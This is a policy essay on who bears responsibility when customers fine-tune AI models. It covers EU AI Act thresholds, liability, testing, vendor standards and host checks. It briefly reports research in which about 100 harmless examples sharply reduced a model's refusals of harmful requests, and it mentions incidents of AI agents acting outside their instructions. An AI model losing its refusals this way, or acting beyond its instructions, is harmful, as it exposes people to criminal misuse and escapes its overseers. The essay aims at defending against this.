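Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, even if they are based elsewhere. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. How far this protects people from customized models depends partly on who counts as the provider once a customer has changed one.

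### When a customer becomes a provider

The provider is normally the company that trained the model. The European Commission (2025) says in its July guidelines that a customer who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models). One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

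Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the hospital fine-tunes it on 5,000 questions and answers of 500 tokens each. Going through them three times makes 7.5 million tokens. Since the number of weights is the same in both cases, the hospital has used one two-millionth of the original computation. It would need more than three billion questions and answers to reach the threshold.

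A customer who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed limit instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the hospital's tuning takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/370,000 of that limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit.

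One objection is that computation is a poor measure of lost safeguards. Guo and colleagues used 100 harmless examples to make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that the threshold may miss changes that use little computation but alter a model's behaviour and risks.

The Commission argues that a lower threshold would burden many small businesses that build on existing models. It also calls the criterion forward-looking and says it may change. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission also intends to judge significant changes case by case. Someone who deliberately stripped the refusals from a leading model might therefore count as a provider even after very little training. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

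Obligations for customized models would work better if they depended on how much tuning changed the model's behaviour, rather than on how much computation it took. If a tuned model answered many more requests for help with crimes than the original did on a standard test, whoever tuned it would have to repair it or explain why they hadn't.

Below the threshold, responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The law doesn't require customers to tell the provider what they changed, so Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. This arrangement has some merit, because in Laufer and colleagues' model weak rules backfired mainly when they applied only to the downstream firm. It suits a fine-tuning service, where the vendor controls the weights and may even count as the modifier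 itself. It hardly works for an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't know who has downloaded it.

Other EU duties depend on what the finished system does. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes EU amendments published in July 2026 that delayed some of these duties and added a new ban.

| What a business does | Likely consequence under the EU AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
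| Tunes a model with less than a third of the original computation | Usually no duties as a model provider | |
| Uses more than a third | Duties to document the change; risk assessment too if the original has systemic risk | In force since August 2025 |
| Tunes a general model to score loan applicants | May become the provider of a high-risk system, with full duties | December 2, 2027 |
| Offers an image generator without reasonable safeguards against child abuse images or intimate images made without consent | Prohibited if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result | December 2, 2026 |

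The rule in the last row makes into law some of the minimum protections for children that vendors already keep fixed. A vendor presumably can't rely on the original model's refusals if customers' tuning predictably removes them. The rule in the third row would cover a lender like the one in Seth and colleagues' experiment, but not for another year.

### How well can the EU check?

For companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025 (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*), have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. They can expect more questions, including about changes to their models after release.

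The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a reporting channel for downstream firms, which could help a hospital that finds its tuned model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents involving their models, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

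The same newsletter describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. The AI Office can now evaluate any general-purpose model on the market, but a vendor may host thousands of tuned versions of one model, and testing the original won't show how tuning changed them.

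American law covers customization even less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so loosening a self-harm filter for one hospital would fall far below the threshold. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

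Congress has passed no comparable law. In October 2026 the White House ordered leading AI companies to disclose incidents in which their agents had acted outside their instructions. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House had previously presented its requests to them as voluntary. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) discusses whether a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed or replace state laws altogether. A federal minimum seems practical for customized models, since vendors can already vary their settings by customer. If a federal law replaced state rules with weak standards, states could not set stronger ones.

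### Dividing the blame

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took precautions. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a reprinted article, argues that strict liability would shift the risk from society to the companies that expect to profit.

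Lawmakers took up the idea in the autumn of 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, covering users as well as makers (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In Europe the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and several members of the European Parliament are calling for new rules, as Jahangir (2026) hears from one of them in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

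Existing law may already achieve some of what common minimum safeguards are meant to do. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. But Google made and published those summaries itself, so the ruling doesn't settle who is liable when a hospital has retrained a vendor's model.

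Liability would raise L, the vendor's expected cost of loosening a safeguard. How much this helps depends on how courts divide damages between vendor and customer. Suppose a hospital's tuned model would cause expected harm of 100 a year if nobody took precautions. The vendor can prevent 50 of that harm by repairing the model's refusals at a cost of 2, and the hospital can prevent another 30 by introducing stricter logins at a cost of 10. If the hospital pays for all the harm, it introduces the logins, but the vendor has no reason to repair the model unless the contract requires it. If the vendor pays for all the harm, it repairs the model, but the hospital has no reason to change its logins. If they split the damages equally, both act, because the vendor saves 25 by spending 2 and the hospital saves 15 by spending 10. But if the hospital's share is only a quarter, stricter logins would save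 it 7.5, which is less than they cost, so it doesn't introduce them.

A fixed split therefore works only if it suits the case. In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr suggests a more flexible principle for EU duties, under which whoever is best placed to manage a risk is responsible for it. If the same principle applied to liability, the vendor would be liable when a model lost its refusals in the vendor's own fine-tuning service, and the hospital would be liable for a stolen password. If one couldn't pay, the victim could claim from the other. Vendors would then have reason to check that small customers carry insurance.

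A court can apply this principle only if somebody kept records of which version of the model was running and who used it. Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor won't have them. The law could require one of the two companies to keep them, but it would have to specify which one, because each may prefer that the evidence not exist.

Kahn mentions that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a vendor that must pay for a hospital's mistakes may prefer to sell its own medical assistant and control everything about it.

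Liability is a more serious danger to open-weight models. A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from the download to cover the damage, and it can't supervise anyone who retrains the model. Full liability for every later version would probably stop many releases. Lawmakers could limit the developer's liability to harm it could have prevented before release, such as by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, and hold whoever retrained the model responsible for the rest. Victims would still get nothing when that person is anonymous or bankrupt.

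### Who should test a tuned model?

Testing can find lost refusals before anyone uses the model, while liability applies after someone has been hurt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed in November that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators voluntarily. Amodei also wants limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves and on the overall pace of development.

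These proposals concern leading models as their developers build and release them. In June Amodei asked for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). A model could pass all four tests and then stop refusing harmful requests after a customer modifies it, so the tester also has to examine the version the customer will use.

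Fully examining every customized model would cost too much. OpenAI's customers alone had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. If specialists charged a hypothetical $10,000 per model, examining 100,000 models would cost $1 billion. Vendors could instead run a cheap automatic test that compares each model with its original, and have specialists examine a random 1%. The specialists' work would then cost $10 million, or an average of $100 for each of the 100,000 models. The specialists would also need tests written for the customer's business.

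Random checks also need a penalty large enough to make up for their rarity. If a vendor saves $500 by not repairing a model and has a 1% chance of being caught, it gains on average unless the penalty is at least $50,000.

Neither the vendor nor the customer should choose the specialists who test a model, for the same reasons that Gujarat's factories shouldn't choose their auditors. For each tuned model they host, vendors could pay a levy into a central fund, which would assign the specialists at random and have others recheck some of their work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for standards and secure funding for independent evaluators, though it does not say how to stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

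The tester needs enough staff and the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a plan for compulsory tests by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. Under the plan, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute thinks the government could do the testing while there are only about five leading developers. That wouldn't be practical for 100,000 tuned models, so private testers would have to do most of the testing under government supervision.

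Critics accuse Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about the November plan, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some people who want regulation share the criticism. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

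Compulsory testing can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A test that costs $1 million takes 0.01% of revenue from a vendor that earns $10 billion a year and 10% from one that earns $10 million. A levy per tuned model would largely avoid this problem, and officials could write the tests without the vendors. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to watch who drafts the rules, but it doesn't refute the evidence that ordinary tuning weakens refusals. Anthropic would be an especially poor choice to draft rules for tuning. It has offered customers very little tuning, so it would lose much less from strict rules than Google, Amazon or Microsoft would.

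### What rivals may agree among themselves

Vendors could set minimum safeguards without waiting for Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for safety work, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced an information-sharing agreement, and in February 2026 it reported on how members were exchanging information about threats and vulnerabilities.

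Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April 2026 three of the members were also using the Forum to detect competitors who train their models on the answers of American models. Rivals evidently can cooperate through the Forum, at least when the same problem costs each of them money.

A shared minimum standard for fine-tuned models could be modest. Vendors might agree not to release a fine-tuned model until it refuses a common set of plainly criminal requests as often as the original model did. Restoring lost refusals is cheap, and few respectable customers would switch vendors over it. Vendors would find it harder to agree on filters and data retention, because customers notice those and pay for exceptions.

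Competition law limits such agreements but doesn't forbid them all. American courts treat agreements to fix prices or divide up customers as automatically illegal. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the main legal risks for AI developers: limiting output, dividing markets and exchanging sensitive information. Vendors that repair refusals to a common standard do little of this. But a joint decision not to sell frank models to hospitals would restrict output, and sharing the names of customers who had asked for exceptions could help vendors divide the market.

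Safety is a weak legal defence for an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids could lead to unsafe structures.

The International Center for Law and Economics cites a report that members of the Forum were unsure what they could lawfully share, and Lawfare describes fear of an investigation as an obstacle to cooperation on safety. The US competition agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center.

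The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* asks the agencies for a safe harbour (a promise not to prosecute) that would cover AI security and problems such as false answers. That is much broader than minimum safeguards for customizable models require. Customers benefit when vendors compete to give more accurate answers, and vendors should have no reason to coordinate on accuracy.

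Companies in older industries have used safety and environmental standards to limit competition. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. AI vendors could similarly write a standard that open-weight models can't meet. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A common minimum for AI could likewise become a maximum if vendors came to expect that nobody would exceed it.

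Vendors can reduce both risks by publishing the standard, letting any company join, and leaving every member free to be stricter. An independent body should hold the test results so that sales staff never see information about a rival's customers. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September asks leading developers for an agreement, verifiable by third parties, on the pace of development. An agreement on tuned models would need outside verification just as much, since vendors could otherwise follow the standard in public and make exceptions in private.

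### Could hosts act like ports?

Companies download open-weight models from hosting websites, and many rent processors from cloud companies to run them. These websites and cloud companies could refuse models that fail a safety check, as ports refuse dangerous ships.

The law gives websites that host AI models little reason to require safeguards, because the European Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, rather than the website, as its provider. The guidelines do allow a developer to verify users before they download a model, and to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety in its licence, without the model losing its open-source status.

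The right check depends on what the host does. A website that offers downloads should assess what a model could do once somebody has trained away its refusals, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. That takes more work than an automatic test, but the website could limit it to the most capable and most downloaded models. A cloud company that runs the model for customers could test refusals on each tuned version and also filter and monitor its use.

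Cloud companies are better placed than download sites to check that models meet minimum safeguards, because a customer needs processors every day but has to download a model only once. But a cloud company that rents out bare processors may not know which model a customer is running, and a hospital may have chosen such a service to keep its patient records private.

Customers can move to another host, so the main hosts would need a common rule of their own. Ideally, it would include a public list of failing models, so that a model refused by one host would be refused by all of them.

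The strongest objection is that the hosts aren't neutral. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their own models alongside other companies', so each could reject a rival's model as unsafe to keep the customer. Hugging Face's new owner, Nvidia, sells the processors that open-weight models run on, so it has an interest in approving them. An outside body could set the tests and hear appeals, much as European ports inspect ships against international rules instead of their own.

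### Customers who leave and customers who lose

Vendors' agreements and hosts' checks don't cover a business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but the law still does. A health regulator can inspect a hospital whichever model it uses, and a court can hold the hospital liable. A criminal with a downloaded model is much harder to reach, and the only minimum safeguard that would help is a standard for what developers leave out of training.

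A strict minimum for hosted models could increase harm by driving customers away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 customers use a vendor's loosened models and each causes expected harm of 2. A new minimum would reduce this to 1 for each customer who stays, but a customer who leaves for a private open-weight model, with no filter or monitoring, causes 5. If ten leave, total harm falls from 200 to 140. If 25 leave, it stays at 200, and if more leave, it rises. This is a reason to prefer minimums that customers barely notice, such as repaired refusals, over those that block their questions or store their data.

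Regulators could try to close this route by restricting open-weight models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of a "coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, Kahn reports. Altman sells closed models, which is a reason to be cautious about his warning, but Moonshot's rising scores on hacking tests give it some support. The EU has taken a middle course by exempting open-source models from some paperwork while still requiring developers whose models have systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk before and after release.

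Restricting open-weight models would have drawbacks. Much of the research on how tuning weakens refusals, and on how to repair them, used models that anyone can download. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient records in its own building, and they give small companies an alternative when a vendor raises its prices or retires a model they depend on, as OpenAI did in October. The Commission cites similar benefits for research, innovation and economic growth to justify its lighter treatment of open-source models.

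Wide access to tuning matters most to the customers who can least afford compliance. A large hospital group can pay for a $20,000 safety assessment, but a clinic with a $15,000 project to adapt a model to a local language would either give up or tune the model without telling anyone. A $100 levy and an automatic repair would let the clinic go ahead.
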